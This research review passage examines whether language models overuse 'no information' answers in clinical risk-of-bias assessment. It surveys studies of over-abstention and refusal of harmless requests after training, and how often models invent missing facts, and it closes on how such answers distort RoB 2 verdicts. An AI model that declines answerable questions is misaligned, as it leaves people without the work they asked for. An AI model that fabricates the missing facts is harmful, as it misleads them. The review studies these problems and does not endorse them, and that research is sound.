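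*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tests systems on 1,587 claims about clinical trials. The correct answer was "not enough evidence" for 1,025 of them, so a system that always gave this answer would score 65%. Three language models scored between 79% and 84%. A simpler classifier, which scored each retrieved sentence separately, recognised only 5% of the claims that lacked evidence. The researchers combined its scores by comparing support with contradiction, so it usually chose one or the other even when it rated nearly all the evidence as neutral.

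The most direct test is by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They gave four open models 300 real-world claims together with the evidence that human annotators had collected, mixed with passages about other claims. According to the annotators, the evidence supported 105 claims, refuted 105, conflicted on 45 and was insufficient for 45. The models could not search for more evidence, and their reasoning modes were switched off.

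| Model | "Not enough information" answers | Correct, of 45 | Wrong, of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 93 | 33 | 60 (24%) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 151 | 38 | 113 (44%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 139 | 36 | 103 (40%) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 218 | 42 | 176 (69%) |

All four models abstained far more often than the annotators' labels warranted. Some of the wrong abstentions may have been on claims with conflicting evidence, where "not enough information" is a less serious error. But Qwen 3.5 27B got only 44 claims of that kind wrong, so at least 69 of its wrong abstentions were on claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted.

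The two Qwen models differed mostly on supported claims, where the 27B model was right on 44 and the 9B model on 72. They were almost equal on refuted claims (73 and 74). One possible reason is that a single contradiction can refute a claim, but a strict reader needs evidence for every part of a claim before calling it supported. A model this strict would also be less likely to infer concealment from "centralized randomization".

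Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the annotators' evidence and left only the unrelated passages. The two Qwen models, and two more elaborate procedures built from them, then gave a verdict on only 7% to 14% of claims. Missing evidence therefore greatly increases abstention, but the same models abstained too often even with the evidence.

The evidence in this test was still mixed with irrelevant text that could have confused a model. Ling and colleagues' logic questions included every premise needed for the answer, and the reference answers followed from the rules of logic. Models still abstained on about a third of the questions when "Unknown" was an option, and neither missing evidence nor disagreement between experts can explain those abstentions.

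## Which stage of training makes models abstain

If safety training makes models overuse "no information" (NI), abstention should rise at the stage of training that contains the safety data. To test this, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved after each stage. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only their finished models, so outsiders can't run the test on GPT-4o or Claude. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints for its Tülu 3 and Olmo models, along with the training data.

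Developers train these models with instruction tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. They can include safety data in more than one stage, and every stage also contains other data. A jump in abstention after one stage therefore narrows the search for the cause but doesn't identify it.

### Recognising unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the Tülu 3 checkpoints on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and the paper tested the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A reply counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out a problem with the question. A language model classified the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

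| Checkpoint | Abstention recall, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Preference training raised average recall by 0.10 at both sizes. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.08 in the larger model but not in the smaller one, where a sharp drop on one kind of question offset gains on most others. Reinforcement learning lowered recall by 0.01 or 0.02. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers makes models worse at handling uncertainty. Such small drops are weak evidence for this, although the team found larger ones in models trained specifically for reasoning.

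The sharp drop was on questions with missing context, where the text lacks a detail needed to answer. One set, for example, asks about computer science papers that do not always contain the answer. Missing-context questions are the closest match to NI, which is for trial reports that leave something out. After instruction tuning, Tülu 3 abstained on fewer of these questions than the base model did.

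If the safety data in this stage teach models to abstain when evidence is missing, the safety explanation predicts the opposite. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few questions with missing context. A model trained almost entirely on texts that contain the answer may learn to answer every time.

However, recall covers only unanswerable questions, so it does not measure overuse of NI, which means abstaining on answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. They found it close to 1 for most models on most question sets and concluded that models rarely over-abstain. But when few questions are answerable, precision can be high even if a model over-abstains. For example, a model that abstains on all of 90 unanswerable questions and on half of 10 answerable ones has a precision of about 95%.

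Comparisons with base models can also overstate how often those models abstain, because a grader may count unfinished replies as abstentions. Moon found this with SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. Under a scoring rule with a 50% threshold, his grading model counted 72% of replies as abstentions before instruction tuning and 10% after. The earlier checkpoint had not learned to give short answers, so most of its replies hit the length limit, and the grader treated many of these as abstentions. If something similar happened with the Llama base models, part of the drop on missing context is an artefact.

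The effect of post-training also depends on who does it. Meta's post-trained version of the 8B model had an average recall of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the finished Tülu 3 model built on the same base.

### A probe of Olmo 3's layers

To find the source of over-abstention on answerable questions, Ling and colleagues tested three versions of Olmo 3 7B on the computer-generated logic puzzles from their main experiment: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and RL-Zero, which the developers trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

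A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, then converts its internal state after the last layer into a probability for each possible next word. Ling and colleagues applied this conversion after every layer. This shows roughly which answer would have been most probable if processing had stopped there.

They did this with two versions of each prompt. One allowed only PROVED and DISPROVED as answers, and the other added UNKNOWN and explained when to choose it. For each version, they calculated

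L = log [P(UNKNOWN) / (P(PROVED) + P(DISPROVED))]

and then measured how much L rose when the prompt offered UNKNOWN. Averaged over the last eight layers, where the effect was concentrated, the rise was 13.9 for the instruction-tuned version, 4.7 for the base model and 0.63 for RL-Zero. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.63 nearly doubles the odds of UNKNOWN, and a rise of 4.7 multiplies them by about 110. Ling and colleagues conclude that the effect comes mainly from instruction tuning.

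However, the probe does not measure how often each version would choose UNKNOWN. Suppose that offering the option raises its probability from one in ten million to 10% in one model, and from 1% to 50% in another. L rises by 13.9 in the first model and only 4.6 in the second, but the second is five times as likely to abstain. Instruction tuning teaches models to keep to the permitted answers, so a tuned model may give UNKNOWN almost no probability until the prompt allows it. Some of the large rise in L could come from this training rather than from a preference for abstaining.

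Ling and colleagues also prompted the three versions differently, giving the base model plain text and the other two a chat format. RL-Zero never had instruction tuning, so its result does not show how reinforcement learning affects an instruction-tuned model. The step from the base model to the instruction-tuned version also included more than ordinary instruction tuning. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which used the same family of models, the developers first tuned Olmo 3 on examples with written-out reasoning and then on ordinary instructions. The base model had already seen some instruction data before this tuning.

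Moon's measurements of actual replies fit Ling and colleagues' conclusion better than these objections might suggest. On 200 factual questions, RL-Zero, the version without instruction tuning, abstained on 18% when the prompt stated no scoring rule and on 20% when instructed to abstain below a 75% chance of being right. The same instruction raised abstention from 14% to 70% in the finished Olmo 3 Instruct model. When only replies that declared an abstention in the first sentence were counted, RL-Zero's rate with the instruction was 1%.

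### Four training recipes compared

The finished Instruct model had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning, so separating their effects requires Moon's comparison of training stages. He gave checkpoints from four open models 1,000 factual questions with the 75% rule.

| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 48% | 70% | 70% |
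| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7% | 12% | 10% |

All four models had instruction tuning, but only Olmo 3 abstained often afterwards, so this stage does not always lead to frequent abstention. The content of the training data may explain the difference. Preference training then raised the abstention rate by 22 percentage points in Olmo 3 and by at most five in the others. The last stage had little effect on the rate in any of the models.

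The four models are not independent cases, because Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 had nearly the same post-training, and the preference data for both of them and for SmolLM3 came from the same source. The table has no base models, so it can't show whether instruction tuning raised or lowered abstention.

Moon's test and AbstentionBench both include Tülu 3. Preference training raised the 8B model's recall on AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions from 0.43 to 0.53, while its abstention rate on Moon's answerable questions rose only from 5% to 6%. This looks more like a better ability to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones than a general tendency to abstain. The two tests used different questions and prompts, so this comparison is loose.

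Preference training also made the models more confident. Moon measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability a model gave its chosen answer minus its accuracy. Preference training raised this gap in all four models, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes a similar trend in Tülu 3, whose confident errors increased with preference training and again with reinforcement learning.

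Olmo 3 abstained more after preference training even though its confidence rose, which on its own should have made it abstain less. Its cut-off for answering may have risen faster than its confidence. Alternatively, confidence on multiple-choice questions may differ from the confidence that governs abstention on open ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. In the reasoning models it covers, confidence after instruction tuning was particularly informative during the reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it was most informative once the reasoning was complete, but a poor guide before the reasoning began.

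### A default "can't answer" signal in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity and found that the model declines to answer factual questions by default. A question about a familiar subject activates features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. These features "inhibit this default circuit", a researcher told VentureBeat, and the model then answers. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact requested, the default can still switch off, and the model may invent an answer.

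A default like this could make a model abstain too often even on questions that don't seem dangerous, because it would decline whenever too little in the prompt was familiar enough to switch the signal off. But Anthropic's finding concerns facts that the model recalls from training, and it is not known whether the same signal affects answers to RoB 2 questions, which are about facts in a supplied report.

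Anthropic examined a finished model, so the finding does not show which stage of training is responsible. A base model that only continues text has no obvious reason to decline questions by default, which suggests that the default comes from post-training. Safety examples, examples of admitting ignorance, or both could produce it. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that open models represent "cannot answer" and safety refusal in distinct but partly overlapping ways, so training on one could affect the other.

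### Separating safety examples from "I don't know" examples

The probe and Olmo 3's high abstention rate both suggest that instruction tuning makes models abstain. Neither shows that safety data in particular is responsible, because instruction data can also include examples where the right reply is "I don't know". Ling and colleagues argue that training mixes several kinds of abstention. A model may decline because the question has no answer, because it couldn't work the answer out, or because declining seems safer. People who rate the replies often can't tell these apart, so all three can earn the same reward. This could plausibly explain over-abstention, but Ling and colleagues didn't vary the training data in any of their experiments.

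Researchers who have varied safety data, including Bianchi and colleagues, have mostly measured refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models trained on safety data plus about 22,000 general instructions from a standard collection refused many harmless requests. They refused far fewer when the general instructions were replaced with only 248 harmless examples chosen to resemble the harmful ones. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) varies the harmless examples and their ratio to harmful ones, and it also measures refusals. A model that stops refusing harmless requests could still choose NI too often.

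A test of the safety explanation would have to vary the safety examples while keeping the "I don't know" examples fixed. Even a few stray "I don't know" examples could distort the result, judging by the subtitle of *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), "One Example Is Enough to Change When a Reasoning Model Abstains". The clearest design would train four versions of one base model. The last two columns of the table show how much abstention on answerable questions each explanation predicts.

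| Version | Safety examples | "I don't know" examples | If safety data are the cause | If "I don't know" data are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | included | included | high | high |
| B | included | removed | high | low |
| C | removed | included | low | high |
| D | removed | removed | low | low |

If all four versions abstained equally often, the cause would be something other than the two kinds of data, perhaps the chat format or the models' tendency to follow instructions about permitted answers. If only version A abstained often, it would take both kinds of data together to produce the effect.

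The experiment could run as follows:

1. Sort the instruction data into safety examples, "I don't know" examples and everything else. Some replies belong to both of the first two groups, such as one that declines to diagnose a patient without test results. Remove these from all four versions and study them separately.
2. Replace whatever is removed with ordinary examples of similar length, so that every version gets the same amount of training. Keep the harmless examples that resemble harmful requests the same throughout.
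3. Train each version several times with different random seeds, to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Give every version harmful requests. Versions A and B should refuse more of them than C and D, or the safety examples had no effect worth testing.
5. Ask RoB 2 signalling questions about complete trial reports, and ask them again after deleting the passages that contain the answers. Offer NI both times.

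The last step gives the two abstention rates needed to calculate d′ and c for each version. If safety data are the cause, adding them should lower c even without any "I don't know" examples. A lower c means the model abstains more readily. If d′ rises and c stays the same, the data have made the model better at noticing missing information but not more cautious.

A complete test would also have to cover preference training, because Olmo 3's abstention rose by another 22 points at that stage. The researchers would have to sort the preference comparisons in the same way and repeat the experiment, starting from a single instruction-tuned checkpoint.

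## Whether stronger models abstain more

A stronger model might abstain more in three senses. It might abstain on a larger share of all questions (a higher abstention rate), of the questions it could have answered (more over-abstention), or of the unanswerable questions (higher abstention recall). Higher recall would be an improvement, but more over-abstention would be a fault.

The three can move in different directions. For example, suppose two models answer 100 factual questions from memory, and each abstains on half of the questions it can't answer. The weaker model can answer 30, so it abstains on 35. The stronger model can answer 70, so it abstains on 15. The stronger model abstains less overall, although both abstain on the same share of the questions they can't answer.

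### The four ROBOTO2 models

Chintalapati and colleagues linked the overuse of "no information" (NI) to the stronger models, but the results from the four models they tested give this little support. Ranked from weakest to strongest by F1 with five paragraphs of text, GPT-3.5 abstained on 2% of questions, Llama 3.3 70B on 29%, GPT-4o on 48% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 34%. Abstention rose with accuracy, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained less than GPT-4o. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, four match the accuracy ranking at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a match one time in six.

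Most of the pattern comes from GPT-3.5. Among the other three models, Llama and Claude abstained about equally often on questions the experts had answered, and only GPT-4o differed noticeably. GPT-3.5 may not have been the weakest model, since its answers matched the experts' about as often as GPT-4o's did, and it scored higher than Llama and GPT-4o when given a single paragraph of text.

The four models also came from three developers and differed in age, so even a perfect ranking could not have separated the effects of strength and training.

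### Larger models of the same family

Comparing different sizes of one model family removes some of these differences. In an influential early study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues found that early models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families often avoided questions, while larger and more heavily post-trained ones avoided fewer and gave more wrong answers instead. Some developers have since released models that decline to answer much more often, so this result no longer describes the field as a whole.

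Kirichenko and colleagues found that model size made almost no difference on AbstentionBench. Llama 3.1 chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall. GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored close to much smaller open models, and Qwen 2.5 32B was among the best. The type of question mattered far more than the model. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

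More accurate models did not reliably have higher recall either. They abstained more on school mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed the necessary facts, but less on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training.

Ling and colleagues examined answerable questions instead. They gave their true/false logic puzzles, with an "Unknown" option, to base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 in four sizes. As size increased, the tuned models abstained less and the base models abstained more, until their rates were nearly equal. In the two small sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and abstention. On the computer-generated puzzles, each percentage point of accuracy gained from tuning came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. In the two large sizes, tuning still raised accuracy but added almost no abstention.

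Ling and colleagues conclude that larger size reduces the problem. A simpler explanation is that larger models find the puzzles easier, since the researchers also found that abstention rises with the number of steps in a proof. In that case, larger models may be just as likely to abstain when they can't solve a puzzle, but can solve more of them. The rise among base models is harder to explain. A small base model's answers may depend little on the list of permitted answers, while a larger one's may be more influenced by the inclusion of "Unknown".

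The fact-checking test by Pavlíček and colleagues gave the opposite result. Qwen 3.5 27B abstained wrongly almost twice as often as the 9B model, but correctly only slightly more often. The test compared only one pair of models, so this could be a peculiarity of Qwen 3.5. It could also reflect the task, since a stronger model may detect more gaps in the evidence, while logic puzzles have no such gaps.

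### Questions about what a camera saw

*AbstainEQA* is a test of abstention for household robots, and its results can be used to calculate all three rates for the same models. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, had models answer 3,272 questions about recorded tours of indoor spaces. Half of the questions were answerable. The other half lacked necessary information, such as which white cabinet a person meant in a room with several, or the measurements needed to calculate a bedroom's area.

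Wu and colleagues reported recall and precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. Because the test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the share of answerable questions on which a model abstained is

F = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The smallest Qwen3-VL model had 23.6% recall and 66.5% precision, so F is about 12%. The table gives the same calculation and discriminability (d′) for four model sizes.

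| Qwen3-VL model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 24% | 12% | 18% | 0.46 |
| 4B | 28% | 7% | 17% | 0.92 |
| 8B | 34% | 7% | 21% | 1.03 |
| 32B | 31% | 4% | 18% | 1.21 |

The largest model abstained about as often overall as the smallest, but it abstained on more of the questions where that was the correct response and on far fewer of the others, an improvement the overall rate doesn't show.

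The pattern did not hold across model families. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall of any model, at 43%, compared with 91% for people. GPT-4o reached 32%, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 22%, less than the 29% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never abstained (1%). On questions that asked for information missing from the recording, the type closest to NI, the small Qwen model reached 83%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86% and well above GPT-5's 52%. Wu and colleagues suggest that training objectives and how a model combines images with text matter more than size.

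### Training models to reason

In AbstentionBench, reasoning training made models worse at abstaining, although it makes them more accurate on many tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built on, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects such models train on most. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem.

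The researchers also varied the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). Accuracy rose with more reasoning, but recall stayed flat on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models' written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their final answers.

The robot test suggests that recall fell in the larger models because they became readier to answer all questions, not because they became worse at recognising unanswerable ones. The reasoning version of the 32B Qwen3-VL model abstained on 22% of unanswerable questions, compared with 31% for the ordinary version, and on 2% of answerable ones, compared with 4%. Its d′, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of question apart, was slightly higher, at 1.28 compared with 1.21. In the 8B model, both rates fell and d′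 hardly changed. Only the 2B model became clearly better at telling the two kinds apart.

If this carried over to risk-of-bias work, a reasoning model would choose NI less often, whether or not NI was the correct answer. But the two reasoning models in AbstentionBench date from early 2025, and developers may have changed how they train such models since then.

### Too much abstention and too little in the same models

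A model can abstain too often on answerable questions and too rarely on unanswerable ones. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, found both errors in a test that combined video, sound and text. All three were initially about the same thing, such as a barking dog, and the question asked for a fact about it. The researchers then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. Each question had four answers and an option to abstain, and human annotators decided when abstaining was correct.

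These rates are for the artificially generated material, when models answered without first writing out their reasoning. The ten-model average is calculated from the published rates.

| Sources replaced | People | Average of ten models | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| One | 0% | 10% | 18% | 6% |
| Two | 1% | 24% | 44% | 20% |
| All three | 98% | 52% | 81% | 60% |

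When one source was intact, the annotators nearly always thought it was enough to answer the question, but the models abstained about a quarter of the time. The models abstained only half the time when all three sources conflicted, although people almost always did.

Abstaining is defensible when two of the three sources have been replaced and point elsewhere, even if the remaining source supports one of the listed answers. It is harder to justify when only one source has been replaced, because the other two still agree.

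Gemini 2.5 was the most accurate of the ten models on unaltered material, at 96.5%, compared with 89.8% for Gemini 2.0. It also abstained less than Gemini 2.0 in every row of the table. If we treat questions with two replaced sources as answerable and those with three as unanswerable, d′ is about 1.05 for Gemini 2.0 and 1.08 for Gemini 2.5, so Gemini 2.5 was hardly better at telling the two apart. It mainly had a higher threshold for abstaining, so it avoided many wrong abstentions but also missed many right ones.

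Accuracy and abstention had no clear relationship across the ten models. VideoLLaMA2 tied for the third-highest accuracy on unaltered material and Phi-4 had the lowest, but both rarely abstained in any condition.

### Facts from memory

The most recent evidence on frontier models comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no documents or search tools. They are told that abstaining is better than being wrong, so they should answer only if confident.

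A grading model labels each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question, for example, asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave an incorrect answer:

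Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

It is easy to misread this as the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and the other 10% incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%. From the two published figures we can calculate approximately how often a model abstained:

Abstention rate ≈ (1 − accuracy) × (1 − hallucination rate)

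GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so its abstention rate was 0.61 × 0.19, or about 12%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36%. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports a hallucination rate of 48% for the model, so its abstention rate was 0.64 × 0.52, or about 33%.

The formula slightly overstates abstention because it counts partly correct answers as abstentions. It gives 62% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Jackson and colleagues report that the lowest attempt rate among their 36 models was 42%, meaning that model abstained on 58% of the questions. That model was almost certainly Haiku. If so, about 4% of its responses were partly correct.

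For later models, Artificial Analysis often highlights a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect answers. The abstention rate is therefore 100 − 2 × accuracy + net score. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59% and an abstention rate of about 37%.

| Model | Date of results | Correct | Abstained, of all questions | Abstained, of questions not answered correctly |
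|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 12% | 19% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 22% | 36% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about March 2026 | 56% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about March 2026 | 55% | 23% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | about April 2026 | 57% | 6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about August 2026 | 61% | 15% | 38% |
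| GPT-6 Astra | about September 2026 | at most 65% | at least 14% | at least 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | late 2026, version 1.1 | 68% | 10% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | late 2026, version 1.1 | at most 66% | at least 16% | at least 47% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | late 2026, version 1.1 | 59% | 37% | 89% |

Rounding in the published figures can shift the calculated rates by a point or two. The rates for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are limits instead of exact values because neither model was among the three most accurate entries at the setting that gave its best net score.

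The last three rows come from a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000 according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This lowered most models' scores, so rows from different versions are not strictly comparable, but Claude Fable 5.1's abstention rate changed little. It was 9% on the earlier version, calculated from the 67% accuracy and net score of 43 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and is 10% on version 1.1.

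Accuracy rose greatly over the year these results cover, but abstention did not rise or fall with it. Four models with accuracies between 55% and 59% abstained on 4%, 6%, 23% and 37% of questions. Some of the weakest models abstained most. In a table from about August 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small can't have answered many questions correctly, so to get such a low rate it must have declined most of them.

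These figures do not measure over-abstention, because nobody made the models guess on the questions they declined, and they might have got some of them right. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has a hallucination rate of only 4% on version 1.1, but its net score was no higher than 46, the third-place score, so it must have abstained on about half of the questions or more. Those abstentions may have been justified, or the model may have withheld many correct answers, as GPT-4o did when Kumaran and colleagues offered it the option to abstain.

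The right amount of abstention also depends on how harmful a mistake is. The net score adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives nothing for abstaining. A model therefore gets the best expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If an assessor considers a wrong answer three times as harmful as a correct answer is useful, that threshold should rise to 75%.

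### A training choice or an effect of capability

Models with similar knowledge can abstain at very different rates, which suggests that developers influence abstention separately from capability. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy in November 2025, but Grok 4 abstained almost twice as often.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are a clearer case because they come from one developer and one series. In figures Artificial Analysis published in about March, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one percentage point less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro but abstained 19 points more often. It answered 22% of questions incorrectly, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly all the extra abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers, unless the newer model also knew more and its new correct answers offset others that it withheld. Gemini 3 Pro's 4% abstention rate may have consisted largely of partly correct answers, in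 which case it hardly ever declined a question.

By contrast, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, although its net score was better. The accuracy and net score that Artificial Analysis listed for Opus 5 at its highest effort setting imply a hallucination rate of about 62%, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figure.

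The ranking of developers has also reversed. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 models have the two lowest rates, while Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply a rate of 69%. If capability determined how often models abstain, developers whose models all became more capable should not have traded places. Changes in training are the most likely cause, although effort settings can also affect the results.

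*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The study tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the models' training, obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. It combined three measures into a score from 0 to 1. Two rewarded abstaining, hedging or avoiding false claims, and the third compared a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, even though nearly all the models did almost perfectly when they only had to find a fact in a document.

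Şenol and colleagues conclude that the ability to find stated information does not explain the differences. That is reasonable, but every model scored near the maximum on their reading test, so the results can't show much about the effect of ability in general. A harder test might have separated the models. The researchers also chose questions that the models should not be able to answer, so a model that always abstained would have done well on the two measures of restraint.

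### Why recalling facts differs from judging a trial report

When models answer from memory, they have less reason to abstain as they learn more facts. In a risk-of-bias assessment, however, the information has to come from the trial report, and a model's extra knowledge can't fill in what the report omits. A stronger model may choose NI less often because it finds details that a weaker one overlooked, such as a dropout figure. It may also choose NI more often because it notices that a phrase such as "patients were randomised" doesn't describe any method.

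AA-Omniscience also tells models to answer only if they are confident, whereas RoB 2 provides "probably yes" and "probably no" for when the assessor is unsure. A model that had learned to follow AA-Omniscience's rule everywhere would choose "no information" too often on RoB 2.

How often a model abstains on one task can be a poor guide to how often it abstains on another. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, 48%, meaning it declined or only partly answered about half of the questions it did not get right. In the robot test, it abstained on only 1% of unanswerable questions. GPT-5 abstained much less than Claude on factual questions and much more on questions about recordings. Prompt wording may explain part of this difference, because AA-Omniscience explicitly encourages abstention. In the robot test, adding instructions about abstaining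 raised Qwen2.5-VL 7B's recall from 29% to as much as 76%, but also made it abstain on most of the answerable questions.

### Answers to the three questions

Stronger models do not generally abstain more. The abstention rate varies widely among models of similar accuracy, and it can stay the same within a model family even as the larger models get better at abstaining in the right cases. Developers can also raise or lower the rate from one release to the next.

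On answerable questions, larger models usually abstain less than smaller ones in the same family, as the Gemma 4 chat models and Qwen3-VL did. The Qwen 3.5 fact-checkers were an exception. Their result is relevant because judging a claim against supplied evidence is more like risk-of-bias work than solving logic puzzles is. GPT-4o's many unnecessary NI answers are better explained by a trait of that model than by its strength. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026 on RoB 2 signalling questions, so it is unknown whether those models overuse NI.

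A stronger model does not necessarily abstain when it should. Model size alone had almost no effect on abstention recall in AbstentionBench and only a modest effect in Qwen3-VL, and reasoning training often lowered recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement on factual questions suggests that developers can raise abstention recall considerably without making a model more accurate.

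## How cautious answers distort overall verdicts

An unnecessary "no information" (NI) does harm only if it changes the verdict on a trial. On some RoB 2 questions NI has no effect, but on others a single NI is enough to rule out a low-risk judgement. Several NI answers in one domain can lead to a "high risk" judgement.

### Where "no information" changes a domain judgement

Higgins and colleagues set out the rules for each domain in a flowchart and a table. For a trial with no flaws, an assessor gives reassuring answers to 13 signalling questions and skips the other nine. The table shows what happens if the assessor changes one of those 13 answers to "no information" (NI).

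| Effect of a single NI | Questions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 (random sequence), 1.3 (differences at the start), 4.1 (inappropriate measurement) |
| Depends on the follow-up questions it triggers | 2.1 and 2.2 (participants or staff knew the treatment), 3.1 (complete outcome data), 4.3 (outcome assessors knew the treatment) |
| At least "some concerns" | 1.2 (hidden sequence), 2.6 (suitable analysis), 4.2 (measurement could differ), 5.1 (analysis plan), 5.2 and 5.3 (selected result) |

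On question 1.1, "no information" (NI) counts the same as "yes" as long as the sequence stayed hidden, while "probably no" would lead to "some concerns". When a question is about signs of a problem, NI generally counts as finding none, but questions 4.2, 5.2 and 5.3 are exceptions.

A chain of NI answers can produce a "high risk" judgement in three domains:

- Deviations from intended interventions. NI at 2.6 leads to question 2.7, on whether an unsuitable analysis could have changed the result much. NI there gives "high risk".
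- Missing outcome data. NI at 3.1 leads to 3.2, which has no NI option. If the assessor answers "no" there and NI at 3.3 and 3.4, the result is "high risk".
- Measurement of the outcome. NI at 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 gives "high risk".

In each chain of questions, the last question separates "some concerns" from "high risk", and answering "no information" (NI) there counts the same as answering "yes". For the randomisation process, an NI answer to question 1.2 leads to "high risk" only if differences between the groups also suggest a problem. For selection of the reported result, NI answers alone never lead to a verdict worse than "some concerns".

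Habitually answering "no information" has different effects from habitually answering "probably no". Suppose one rater answers "no" to question 3.2 and "no information" to every other question, while another rater answers "probably no" to every question.

| Domain | NI throughout | "Probably no" throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | some concerns | high risk |
| Deviations from intended interventions | high risk | some concerns |
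| Missing outcome data | high risk | low risk |
| Measurement of the outcome | high risk | low risk |
| Selection of the reported result | some concerns | some concerns |

The second rater reaches "high risk" only because "probably no" at 1.2 means that staff could probably foresee the next assignment.

### Missing data in one trial

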